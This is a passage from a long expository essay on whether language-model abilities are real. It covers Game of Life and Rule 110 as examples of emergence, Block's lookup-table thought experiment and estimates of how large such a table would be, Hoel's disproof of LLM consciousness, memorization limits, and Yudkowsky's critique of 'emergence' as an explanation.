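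The cells are fixed places on the grid that can only switch on and off, so none of them has moved. Of the five that are on at time 4, just one was on at time 0, and that one was off at time 3. The rule of the game contains nothing about gliders or speed, but it is still true and useful to say that a glider travels diagonally at one cell every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that in 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells further right, if nothing gets in its way, without working out the grids in between.

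### Dennett's test for a real pattern

A skeptic could reply that the motion is an illusion, like the running lights on a theater sign. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) proposed deciding such questions by how far one can compress a description.

Dennett printed six pictures of 900 dots each. The same program had made all six, by drawing alternating black and white bars and then adding random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It is shorter to send "bars ten dots wide" and then list the exceptions, provided there aren't too many. If the program flips each dot with probability $p$, the best possible code needs on average about

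$$900 \times \left[-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

bits. That is 730 bits when $p$ is a quarter, and the full 900 when $p$ is a half, at which point no trace of the bars is left. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found it.

The glider passes this test easily. A complete record of a thousand-by-thousand grid over a thousand steps takes a billion bits. If the grid holds only one glider, 20 bits give its starting position, a few more give its phase and direction, and the definition of "glider" has to be sent only once. However, Life's rule and the starting grid are also a short description of everything that follows, however messy. The advantage of the glider description is that predicting the grid from it takes less computation than running the rule.

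Dennett's larger example depends on that saving. Streams of gliders can carry signals and other patterns can act as logic gates, so in principle someone could build a computer on the Life grid and have it play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that one such machine, which could also copy itself, would need about $10^{13}$ cells. With cells a millimeter wide, the screen would be three kilometers across. To predict the next chess move from Life's rule alone, an observer would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realizes that the pattern plays chess can look for White's best move instead. This second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but it takes far less work.

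The description "just cells switching on and off" is true of the chess machine but nearly useless for predicting its moves. The same test applies to a language model. If "it translates French" lets people predict the model's outputs with far less computation than the arithmetic requires, then by Dennett's standard the ability is a real pattern in what the model does. Dennett was writing about human beliefs, and he argued only that a "mild" realism about them is quite possibly right, because a parallel view is demonstrably right in simpler cases such as Life.

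### Bedau's criterion: only simulation will tell

Other Life patterns are much harder to predict than the glider. The R pentomino also starts with five cells, but it develops irregularly, leaving debris and emitting gliders. The only known way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps, it settles into a stable state that fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) bases the strict definition of weak emergence on cases like this. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's external conditions and the rule its parts follow, but only by simulation. In Life, the only external condition is the starting grid. The definition is meant to describe the system, not the limits of human knowledge. A being with enormous calculating power would finish the simulation sooner than a person, but would still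 have to run it.

The R pentomino's limited growth therefore counts as weakly emergent. The glider's travel does not, because after four steps anyone can work out the rest. So the most famous emergent object in Life passes Dennett's test and fails Bedau's. What does meet Bedau's criterion, in most cases, is whether a random starting grid will soon produce a glider. Even here there is some regularity to find. By running many random grids, Bedau points out, one can measure how often gliders appear and state the result as a law of probability. (They usually do appear.)

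Nobody has proved that the R pentomino has no shortcut. Bedau concedes this and relies on experience instead. There is a proof, though, that no method can tell for every starting grid whether it will ever settle down. Life can contain a complete computer, so such a method could also tell for every computer program whether it will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do that. This doesn't show that any particular grid is unpredictable, and running the R pentomino for 1,103 steps shows that it settles down.

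The definition is also broad. Bedau accepts that a knife's capacity to slice bread may be weakly emergent from its molecules, and calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception". A later paper, *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, uses Dennett's idea of compressibility to revise the definition so that mere randomness no longer counts. Calling a language model's ability weakly emergent in Bedau's sense therefore does little to show that the ability is special. The claim is also hard to prove, since one would have to show that no analysis of the parameters could reveal the ability without running the model.

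### Rule 110 and universality

Some automata are simpler still. In an elementary automaton the cells form a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on itself and its two immediate neighbors. Three cells can be in eight arrangements, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. This is Rule 110:

| Left, center, right | Next state of center |
|---|---|
| 111 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 |
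| 100 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 |

The right-hand column, read downward, is 01101110, which is the number 110 written in binary. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbors are 1s. All other cells stay the same. From a single 1 in a row of 0s, the pattern grows leftward as 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001 and so on.

In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting state. Cook worked out a proof while he was Wolfram's assistant and published it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). Before this result, the familiar examples of universal systems were computers and programming languages. According to Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110*, people had concluded from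 these examples that a universal system must have fairly complicated rules.

The proof is a chain of translations. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives explicit steps for translating any Turing machine (an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) into a row of 0s and 1s. The most important link is the cyclic tag system, a simple kind of device that can imitate any Turing machine. It has a tape of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of words, which it goes through in order, again and again. At each step it deletes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was a Y, it adds the current word to the end of the tape, and if it was an N, it adds nothing. Either way, it then moves on to the next word. With the words YYY and N and a starting tape of Y, the tape becomes YYY, then YYN, then YNYYY, then NYYYN.

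Rule 110 can in turn imitate cyclic tag systems, with some restrictions on the words, because it has gliders that travel across a regular background. Groups of gliders represent the symbols, and their collisions delete and add symbols. The middle of the starting row encodes the tape. To its right, a pattern that repeats forever encodes the list of words. A repeating pattern on the left supplies more gliders. Cook calculates the gaps between them from the contents of the list so that they don't hit the tape by mistake. The Turing machine halts if and only if the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row.

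### Predictable versions of unpredictable automata

Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes about as much computation as running all of them. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why complex things are hard to understand. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that irreducibility need not rule out all prediction, because people rarely want every detail. They looked for automata that become predictable when described in less detail.

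Their method is a form of coarse-graining, which means replacing many small details with a few summary variables that still predict what happens. They divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and choose a function $P$ that turns each block into a single new cell. If $f$ is the original rule and $a$ is any starting row, they look for a new rule $g$ such that

$$P(f^{N}(a)) = g(P(a))$$

Running the original for $N$ steps and then summarizing must give the same row as summarizing first and then running the new rule for one step.

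Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. But if we group its cells in threes, and count a block as on only when all three cells are on, the blocks follow Rule 128 exactly when checked every three steps. Under Rule 128, a block stays on only if it and both its neighbors were on. A solid run of ten blocks therefore loses one block at each end per step and disappears after five steps, or 15 steps of Rule 146. Some changes to the starting row affect individual cells over an ever wider area without affecting the blocks. Rule 128 is thus an effective theory of Rule 146, meaning a set of laws in coarse-grained variables that works without reference to the level below.

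The same physicists give a more familiar example in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic in which a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs produces a new automaton with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam.

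Altogether, the physicists found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They don't know whether they failed on the other 16 for a deep reason or for lack of computing power. The 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the predictable versions keep almost no information about the original. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible and has a predictable version, but a trivial one. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so if a block of five cells counts as on only when it reads 01010, every block is off after the first step and stays off. A universal automaton with 14 states, designed by Albert and Culik, has a somewhat richer coarse version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure, but the physicists had themselves filled in the unused entries of its rule table with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged.

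So an irreducible system can have predictable large-scale features, but they may not include the ones people care about. Many automata also have several valid coarse versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which summaries work, and observers choose among those according to their interests. Dennett had reached a similar view with a story about two people who both get rich by using different patterns to bet on the same noisy data.

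### From simple rules to simple behavior

Life and Rule 110 show that a system with simple rules need not have simple behavior. Their rules fit in a few lines, yet they can perform any computation a computer can. Someone who says that a language model can't do anything sophisticated because it only predicts the next token is assuming that simple rules produce only simple behavior, unless they have some further reason. But these examples don't show that other systems with simple rules do anything interesting.

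Most simple rules for cellular automata produce dull behavior, so we should expect the same of a system if we know only that it follows such a rule. *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984) sorted one-dimensional automata into four classes. The first settles into a uniform state, the second settles into repeating patterns, and the third looks random. Only the fourth, where localized structures move about and interact, seemed capable of universal computation. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, Rule 110 was the only elementary rule proved to be undecidable, meaning that no method can answer every question about its long-run behavior.

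Universality also depends on the starting state. Rule 110 computes nothing useful until someone has encoded a program in its row, and the encoding is elaborate. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, a page on a wiki about unusual programming languages, nobody knows whether the rule is universal if the starting pattern is finite. Cook notes that a Turing machine that only has to imitate Rule 110 can be tiny, but it needs a much larger program. Similarly, the chess machine on the Life grid would play chess only because someone had written a chess program for it. Gliders, however, turn up in most random grids. The automata therefore give good evidence that simple rules produce moving, interacting objects unaided, but much weaker evidence that they produce skills unaided.

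The comparison with language models is also limited because a trained model is not a simple rule. Its objective and training procedure are simple, but its billions of parameters are not. The 200 lines of code that Today in Tabs cited are like the eight entries of Rule 110, and the trained parameters are like the long starting row. Reading the code reveals little about what the model can do, just as reading the table above reveals little about a particular program running on Rule 110. The parameters also get much of their structure from the training data, so Life's demonstration that a bare rule can produce complexity doesn't carry over directly.

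A network that learns a simple rule from examples is not the same thing as the rule. In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on pairs of Life grids, each grid with its successor. After about 20 rounds of training, it predicted at least 99.9 percent of the symbols correctly, which still allows about one wrong cell on a 32 by 32 grid. When they fed the fully trained model its own predictions, starting from the R pentomino, one wrong cell early on was enough to send the run off course. What the network learned also depended on which examples it saw. Another version, trained only on grids about half full, fell below 80 percent accuracy on some sparser ones.

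### Language models trained on automata

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Patel and colleagues asked whether learning to predict a more complex automaton helps a network with other tasks. They adapted GPT-2's design to read rows of cells instead of words, and trained a separate network on each of a selection of elementary rules. None of the networks was trained on text. For every training example, they ran the rule for 1,000 steps from a random start and cut out a window of 60 steps by 100 cells. The network had to predict the next row or, in some versions, the row five steps ahead. A 2026 experiment also trained transformers on automata, to study abrupt learning.

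Then they froze each network and gave it new tasks, training only new input and output layers, so any difference between the networks had to come from what they had learned on automata. Two tasks were visual puzzles in which the network had to continue a sequence of shapes that changed color and, in the hard version, also moved and rotated. A third was to predict the next move in chess games between strong players, and a fourth was to find the best move in Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps.

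Zhang and colleagues measured the complexity of each rule's output mainly by counting its distinct substrings, so data that is hard to compress scores high. Nearly all the networks eventually solved the puzzles, so the researchers compared how quickly each one reached 80 percent accuracy. For Nim they compared how quickly each one reached 20 percent, and for chess they compared final accuracy. Networks trained on more complex data tended to do better on all four tasks. The correlations were 0.73 for the easy puzzles, 0.63 for Nim, 0.44 for chess and 0.39 for the hard puzzles, all statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rows in the training data, the networks took much longer to learn the easy puzzles, and some never reached 80 percent accuracy, so the way the patterns develop over time seems to matter.

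The effects are modest on the harder tasks. A correlation of 0.44 means that complexity accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in chess accuracy, and that variation was small, with all the networks scoring between roughly 18 and 20.5 percent. A network that predicts a fifth of the moves in strong players' games is also far from playing well.

The "edge of chaos" in the title refers to a further claim, that performance peaks at intermediate complexity and falls when the data become too chaotic. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Zhang and colleagues present it as a qualitative observation and name three chaotic rules, 105, 146 and 150, whose networks did poorly on chess and the hard puzzles. But Israeli and Goldenfeld put 105 and 150 in Wolfram's second class, which produces repeating patterns, though they say the sorting is partly subjective. A more direct measure of chaos, the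 rate at which small differences in the starting row grow, did not correlate significantly with results on either task.

The most interesting finding is that networks trained on complex rules drew on earlier rows they did not need. A network can predict any elementary rule by learning the eight entries of its table and applying them to the latest row, and even the smallest network in the study, with 67,000 parameters, had ample room for this. Yet the amount of attention a network gave to the last ten rows rose with the complexity of its data, with a correlation of 0.66. All the networks were trained to predict the next row, so describing them that way leaves out how they differ. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the more complicated solutions made some networks better at the later tasks. Attention scores can't confirm this, because they show which rows a network draws on but not what it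 does with them.

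## Lookup tables: whether size alone can make a difference

Two systems can give the same answers by very different means. A network that predicts an automaton's next row might apply the eight entries of the rule or use a more roundabout method. If the rows were short enough, it might have stored the right answer for every one in a lookup table, which is a list of inputs with an output beside each. Julian D'Costa's blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* uses multiplication as an example. One chip, with roughly 1,500 transistors, works out 7 × 8 by shifting and adding. Another, with roughly 3,000, holds the products of all 100 pairs of digits and reads off 56. Nobody using the calculator could tell which chip was inside.

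Lookup tables matter to the argument about emergence because they can grow without changing in kind. A table with a billion entries works the same way as one with ten. Even if a big enough table could do everything a language model does, it would differ from a small table only in having more entries, just as Hemingway said the rich differ from other people only in having more money.

### A machine with every reply in storage

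The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a table that can hold a conversation. The target was a view of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. ("Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.)

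A person can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as an imaginary Aunt Bertha would. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up. A tidier version arranges the conversations as a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might say at each point and a single reply to each.

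This machine would reply sensibly to whatever the judge said, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but the games are no evidence of his intelligence. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the kind of processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this explanation and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior.

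Typed conversation is the simplest case, but a table could also control a robot if rounding off light, sound and pressure finely enough would make no difference to how a person acts. Only finitely many sequences of sensations would then be possible in a finite time, and the table could list an action for each. So in principle, storage alone can reproduce any behavior of finite length.

The Chinese room, from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), is better known. In it, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle meant it to apply to any program, whereas Block objects to a very simple kind of processing and thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

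### How large the table would be

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a conversation of 100 tokens, which is about 75 English words. The number of possible texts is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

A lookup table with one entry for each of the about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe could cover all texts of 17 tokens but not of 18. A large language model has perhaps $10^{12}$ parameters, and a table with that many entries could cover all texts of two tokens but not of three.

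The programmers could shrink the table by leaving its own replies out of the input, since the judge's remarks already determine them. If the judge types half the tokens, that leaves $50{,}000^{50}$, or about $10^{235}$ entries. Most of these are gibberish that no judge would type. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates that English carries about five bits of information per word, so the judge's half of the conversation, some 37 words, has about $2^{187}$ likely versions, or $10^{56}$. That is fewer than the number of atoms in the universe, but more than a million times the number in the Earth. Doubling the length of the conversation squares the number of versions, so at 200 tokens the table would again need more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

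Estimates for an hour of conversation are much larger. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that a test takes 100 of them, which gives $10^{1500}$ strings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and counts about $10^{367}$ possible messages. Fifty exchanges would then need about $10^{18{,}350}$ branches. (McDermott writes $10^{17{,}500}$, apparently a slip.)

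Shieber turned the question around and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. If a memory holds $S$ bits and people speak at $\beta$ bits per second, the limit is about

$$t = \frac{\log_2 S}{\beta}$$

At 200 words a minute, $\beta$ is about 16.7. Shieber imagines the universe filled with memory at one bit per Planck volume, far denser than engineers could hope to achieve, and gets a limit of 37 seconds. Making the universe's radius ten times larger adds only 0.6 seconds. Most of that memory would also be too far away to consult in time, because nothing travels faster than light, and allowing for this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a ball of memory a mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimeter, the limit is less than six seconds.

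The only resource a larger lookup table must use more of is storage. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) notes that the time a lookup takes need not grow with the table.

### Why a small system needs structure

Any real machine that converses well for more than a few seconds must therefore compress the table, producing its replies from far fewer stored numbers than there are possible conversations.

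McDermott gives an example of how this could begin. The judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks the machine for the name. A pure table needs one set of branches for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio, all identical except for the name. A programmer could merge them by saving the name in one memory location and inserting it into the reply when the judge asks. With 10,000 possible names, that part of the table becomes 10,000 times smaller. The machine also gains a place that holds the judge's name, which no pure table has. An engineer who found this place could change its contents and predict how the reply would change.

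McDermott bars such shortcuts from the thought experiment because "one man's tricks are another man's trade," meaning that anyone who adds enough of them is doing ordinary AI research. Shrinking the table by a factor of 10,000 only lowers the exponent from 470 to 466. To get down to $10^{12}$ numbers, a programmer or a training procedure has to find regularities almost everywhere, including in grammar, in arithmetic and in the way people change the subject. Multiplication shows how much a good method can save. A table of products for ten-digit numbers needs about $10^{20}$ entries, while a circuit that multiplies by shifting and adding needs to grow only modestly to handle numbers of that length.

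Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, had earlier built this into a defense of the Turing test. A judge sees only a sample of what a machine can do, but a sample can be strong evidence. If a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions correctly, the chance that it gets more than three quarters of $k$ randomly chosen ones right is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

For 100 questions that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in $10^{27}$. So a long enough test can establish that a machine has a general capacity, and such a machine cannot be a lookup table, because the table would not fit in the universe. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether everything that passes the test is intelligent.

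The calculation assumes that the judge chooses questions at random from the whole range. Real judges tend to ask what people usually ask, and a modest stock of prepared replies can answer many of those questions. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, about 200 lines of code, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. To rule out stored replies, a judge has to ask questions that nobody would have prepared for.

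The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that even if two people exchanged $10^{20}$ bits, a lookup table of all their possible conversations would be finite, so a program that passes the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who thinks that no computer could pass must therefore make a claim about resources, for example that every such program needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it. Language models are some evidence against it, since they can hold conversations of many thousands of tokens with a fixed number of parameters.

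Aaronson also relates that many critics answered Searle by saying the Chinese room makes people imagine something simple, like a giant table, which indeed understands nothing. They argued that a compact program that conversed as well would need representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, because nothing else could explain how it did so at that size. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it would mean that one system is sentient and another with identical behavior is not, because the first grows polynomially and the second exponentially.

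The reply is easier to defend if it claims only that a language model has structure, not that it understands. Zip software compresses text by exploiting repeated strings, and no one thinks it understands the text. A language model's size shows that it contains some structure beyond a list of answers, but not what that structure is. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the model, for example for internal models of a subject.

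### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Block foresaw the objection from size and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Similarly, a definition of life that implied that paper clips are alive would be wrong, even if its critics had no better definition. Block adds that the machine might even be physically possible in a region where matter is infinitely divisible, since a small space could then store an unlimited amount.

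Block also considers an amended definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. He replies that this definition concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. That seems right, and Shieber does not deny it. But he argues that a test of behavior can reveal whether a real machine meets the extra condition.

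Block's argument and the argument from size are therefore compatible. An impossible machine is a fair example when the question is what the word "intelligence" means. But ChatGPT runs on real computers, and the claim that it is a lookup table is false because the table would not fit on them.

In the 2008 blog post "GAZP vs. GLUT", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a giant table that imitates a conscious person and asks what process filled it in. So many sensible replies could hardly have ended up in the right places by luck, and Yudkowsky expects to find the consciousness in the process that put them there. Block likewise credits the machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers, but he insists that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because it would still only be searching a list.

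McDermott describes a way to fill the table without writers. Suppose researchers have a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. A compiler, software that translates and optimizes programs, could make a separate copy of the program for every possible first message, with that message built in. It could work out in advance everything that depends on the message, including the reply, and then do the same for every possible second message. After enough rounds, only a list of messages and replies would remain. Each step is mechanical and leaves the program's behavior unchanged. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, finds no plausible candidate, and concludes that the table has whatever mental states the original program had.

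This conclusion is hard to accept. A man can go bald one hair at a time, and the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that he still has hair. McDermott himself observes that the program's store of beliefs, such as the name of Bertha's husband, drops out along the way because it is no longer needed. Block could say that the intelligence was lost with it. The construction does show that retrieving a reply can be trivial even when producing it was not. To fill in the table, the compiler has to do in advance the work that the program would have done in every possible conversation.

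### A disproof of machine consciousness and an answer to it

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, recently used a lookup table to argue that today's language models are not conscious. Hoel starts from how scientists test a theory of consciousness. The theory predicts what a system experiences, if anything, from facts about its inner workings. The scientists infer what it experiences from its behavior, such as what it reports, and compare the two. A theory is trivial if the prediction and the inference can never differ. "Whatever acts conscious is conscious" is trivial in this sense, since it predicts experience from the same behavior that the scientists use to check it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

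1. For any language model with fixed parameters, there is a lookup table with the same outputs. There is also a network with a single, very wide hidden layer that gives those outputs, at least to a close approximation.
2. A theory that calls the table conscious can only be going by its outputs, because there is nothing else of interest in a table. Such a theory is trivial.
3. A theory that calls the language model conscious but not the table must rely on some feature that they don't share, such as the number of layers. If scientists swapped one for the other, the behavior would stay the same and so would their inference, but the prediction would change. The mismatch falsifies the theory.
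4. So no theory that is both falsifiable and nontrivial calls the language model conscious.
5. If a correct theory of this kind exists, the language model is not conscious.

Hoel applies the same reasoning to compression. A table is equivalent to a network with one hidden unit for every possible input, and narrower networks can give the same outputs. The degree of compression can therefore change without affecting behavior, so a theory that ties consciousness to compression fails at step 3. If this is correct, it also defeats the reply to Searle that Aaronson found interesting.

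Hoel says the argument may not apply to people, because they learn continually and no fixed table can substitute for a system that keeps changing. Chatbots appear to learn during a conversation only because the software feeds the whole conversation back into an unchanged network each time. Hoel limits the disproof to basic deployed models such as the original GPT-4 and leaves open whether a network might be conscious while it is being trained.

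D'Costa objects that the argument ignores computational complexity. Step 3 needs an inference about the table, but an inference needs observations, and nobody can observe a table that cannot exist. Pythia-12b, a small, open language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes. It has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and can read up to 2,048 tokens at once, so a table of its outputs for every possible input would take up $1.8 \times 10^{9641}$ bytes. Data centers covering every planet in the galaxy would fall short by a factor of about $10^{9599}$. D'Costa adds that when people see a real machine produce such outputs, they can infer that it has some nontrivial internal structure. This conclusion is much weaker than the post's title, which implies that the machine is conscious.

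In a reply beneath the post, Hoel says that the substitutes don't have to be buildable. If physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, the theory would still have a problem even if the machine were too big to build. Hoel adds that the table is only a convenient extreme case, and that the argument could use the single-layer network or the shortest program that gives the same outputs instead.

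Hoel is right that a thought experiment can use an unbuildable machine, as Block's does. But Hoel also calls the chain from language model to table "literally constructible via known methods" and gives this as a reason the argument is stronger for language models than for people. D'Costa's arithmetic undermines that contrast for any model of useful size. The single-layer network does little to restore it, because the theorem guarantees that such a network exists but not that it is small. The shortest program is small, but it is not obviously mindless in the way a table is, so Hoel needs a separate theorem to include it in the argument.

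Step 3 looks weaker than the step D'Costa attacks. It treats the table's behavior as equally good evidence of experience as the language model's. Block also compares two systems that behave alike, but he concludes that replies stop being evidence of a mind once we know they were stored. Hoel considers counting only human behavior as evidence, and objects that this would also rule out a chatbot's behavior. But a defender of the theory could discount only behavior known to come from stored replies. The chatbot's behavior would then still count, and the swap would no longer falsify the theory.

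### Understanding and ability

Every system in Hoel's chain gives exactly or very nearly the same answers, so even a successful disproof of consciousness would not lower anyone's estimate of what language models can do. Hoel suggests that the models' difficulty with novel situations may be connected to their lack of consciousness. Replacing the model with a table cannot support that connection, because it leaves performance unchanged.

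Block's argument assumes that the machine can reply sensibly to anything, since otherwise it would not be a counterexample. McDermott points out that the possible tables include one that gives a proof or a counterexample for any mathematical conjecture that interests people. A mathematician with access to this table could use its proofs without first settling whether it understood mathematics.

Dismissing warnings about AI because it is "just statistics" requires the premise that a mechanism of the wrong kind cannot have real abilities. A complete lookup table is a counterexample, because it is about as mindless as a mechanism can be but would still have every ability that consists in giving the right output. A critic who could show that language models were lookup tables would have a good case that they understand nothing, but no case that they are harmless.

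The lookup table doesn't support the emergence reply either. Each entry holds the answer to one question, and the table's ability is just the sum of its entries. The table therefore shows that ability doesn't require emergence if space is unlimited.

### Memorization in real models

The critic is right that language models memorize. They can recite famous poems, software licenses and other passages that occur many times in their training data. Some of what looks like skill is therefore recall, and if a test's questions and answers were in the training data, a high score may show little more than that.

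However, a model's size limits how much it could have memorized. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format, they hold about 6 trillion bits. The model trained on about 17 trillion tokens, or about 13 trillion words. At Shieber's five bits per word, that text contains about 64 trillion bits, so the parameters could hold about a tenth of it if they held nothing else. This figure is rough, since computer code and repeated web pages compress better than ordinary prose.

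Even a perfect copy of the training text would contain at most $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ of the $10^{470}$ possible passages of 100 tokens, so it would be nothing like Block's table. This difference also limits the comparison between a language model and a machine that only passes on its programmers' cleverness. Block's programmers had considered every conversation the machine could have, but in nearly every new conversation of any length, a language model gives a reply that none of the people who wrote its training text had written.

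The difference between recall and a learned method is clearer in small networks. A 32-by-32 Game of Life grid has $2^{1024}$ possible states, about $10^{308}$. Berkovich and Buehler's network could have trained on only a tiny fraction of them, so it cannot have looked up its nearly perfect predictions for unfamiliar grids. Its occasional mistakes show that it had not learned the exact rule either.

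"It has only memorized the answers" is a better objection than "it is only a lookup table", because people can test it. If a model has only memorized the answers to some kind of question, its performance should fall as the questions become less like its training text. Block's table would show no such decline, because it has an entry for everything. Addition is easy to check. There are about $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store, so a model that correctly adds nearly all the pairs in a large random sample must be using some method. That method may be a collection of shortcuts that fails at twenty digits, which would be a real limit, but the model can still add ten-digit numbers.

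## The charge that "emergence" explains nothing

People who ask how a language model adds ten-digit numbers sometimes hear that the skill is "emergent", as if that answered the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this kind of answer in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, which puts emergence in the same class as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, and vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special force.

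### Yudkowsky's substitution test

Yudkowsky objects to offering "emergence" as an explanation in its own right. He accepts saying that chemistry "emerges from" interactions between atoms, because quantum electrodynamics supplies a specific model of how. But a behavior is usually defined as emergent if it arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, and Yudkowsky points out that this fits everything larger than a quark. Learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't let anyone make new predictions about minds.

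To show this, Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether its meaning changes. For example, "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" keeps its meaning when it becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing." He also suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical" and asking whether both sentences fit exactly the same set of outcomes.

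We can try this on a sentence about AI from a 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Luccioni and Rogers quote in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023). GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and the report called this "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". If we remove "emergent", the sentence still means that nobody specifically trained GPT-3 to do this or expected it to. Replacing the word with "magical" makes the sentence sound silly but doesn't change the information it gives.

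The rest of the sentence isn't entirely clear either. Luccioni and Rogers note that "not trained for" might mean that the training text contained nothing a model could learn the skill from, or only that the developers didn't know of any such material in it. The second claim is weaker and is mostly about what the developers knew. In 2023, Luccioni and Rogers knew of no way to establish the first.

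The adjective is more informative in "three-digit addition is an emergent ability", if the speaker is using the 2022 definition. It then means that smaller models can't do such sums and larger ones can, though it still doesn't explain why.

A sentence in the philosopher Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) does much worse. After considering several proposed causes of sudden gains in ability, including scale and the examples in a prompt, Havlík writes that the gains are emergent because neural networks are "a new field of complexity that leads as a whole to emergent behaviour". Replacing "emergent" with "magical" here would tell us just as much about which network will gain which ability, and when. Havlík insists that emergence is not mystical, and elsewhere names things that do matter, such as a network's design and its training data, but here Havlík uses the word in place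 of a cause.

Other people use the word this way too. In *Is Emergence Magic?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter collected texts about "the power of emergence" and complained that people describe termite mounds, but not computers, as emergent. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), a complexity science paper, calls it "a great disservice" to sell the field by mystifying its central term. Critics also accuse AI companies of using the word to avoid responsibility for their products.

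So Yudkowsky is right that "emergence" doesn't explain anything, but the emergence reply doesn't use it as an explanation. Turner's comparison between tokens and atoms works without the word "emergence". His objection would apply if someone asked Turner how a model translates French and Turner answered "by emergence".

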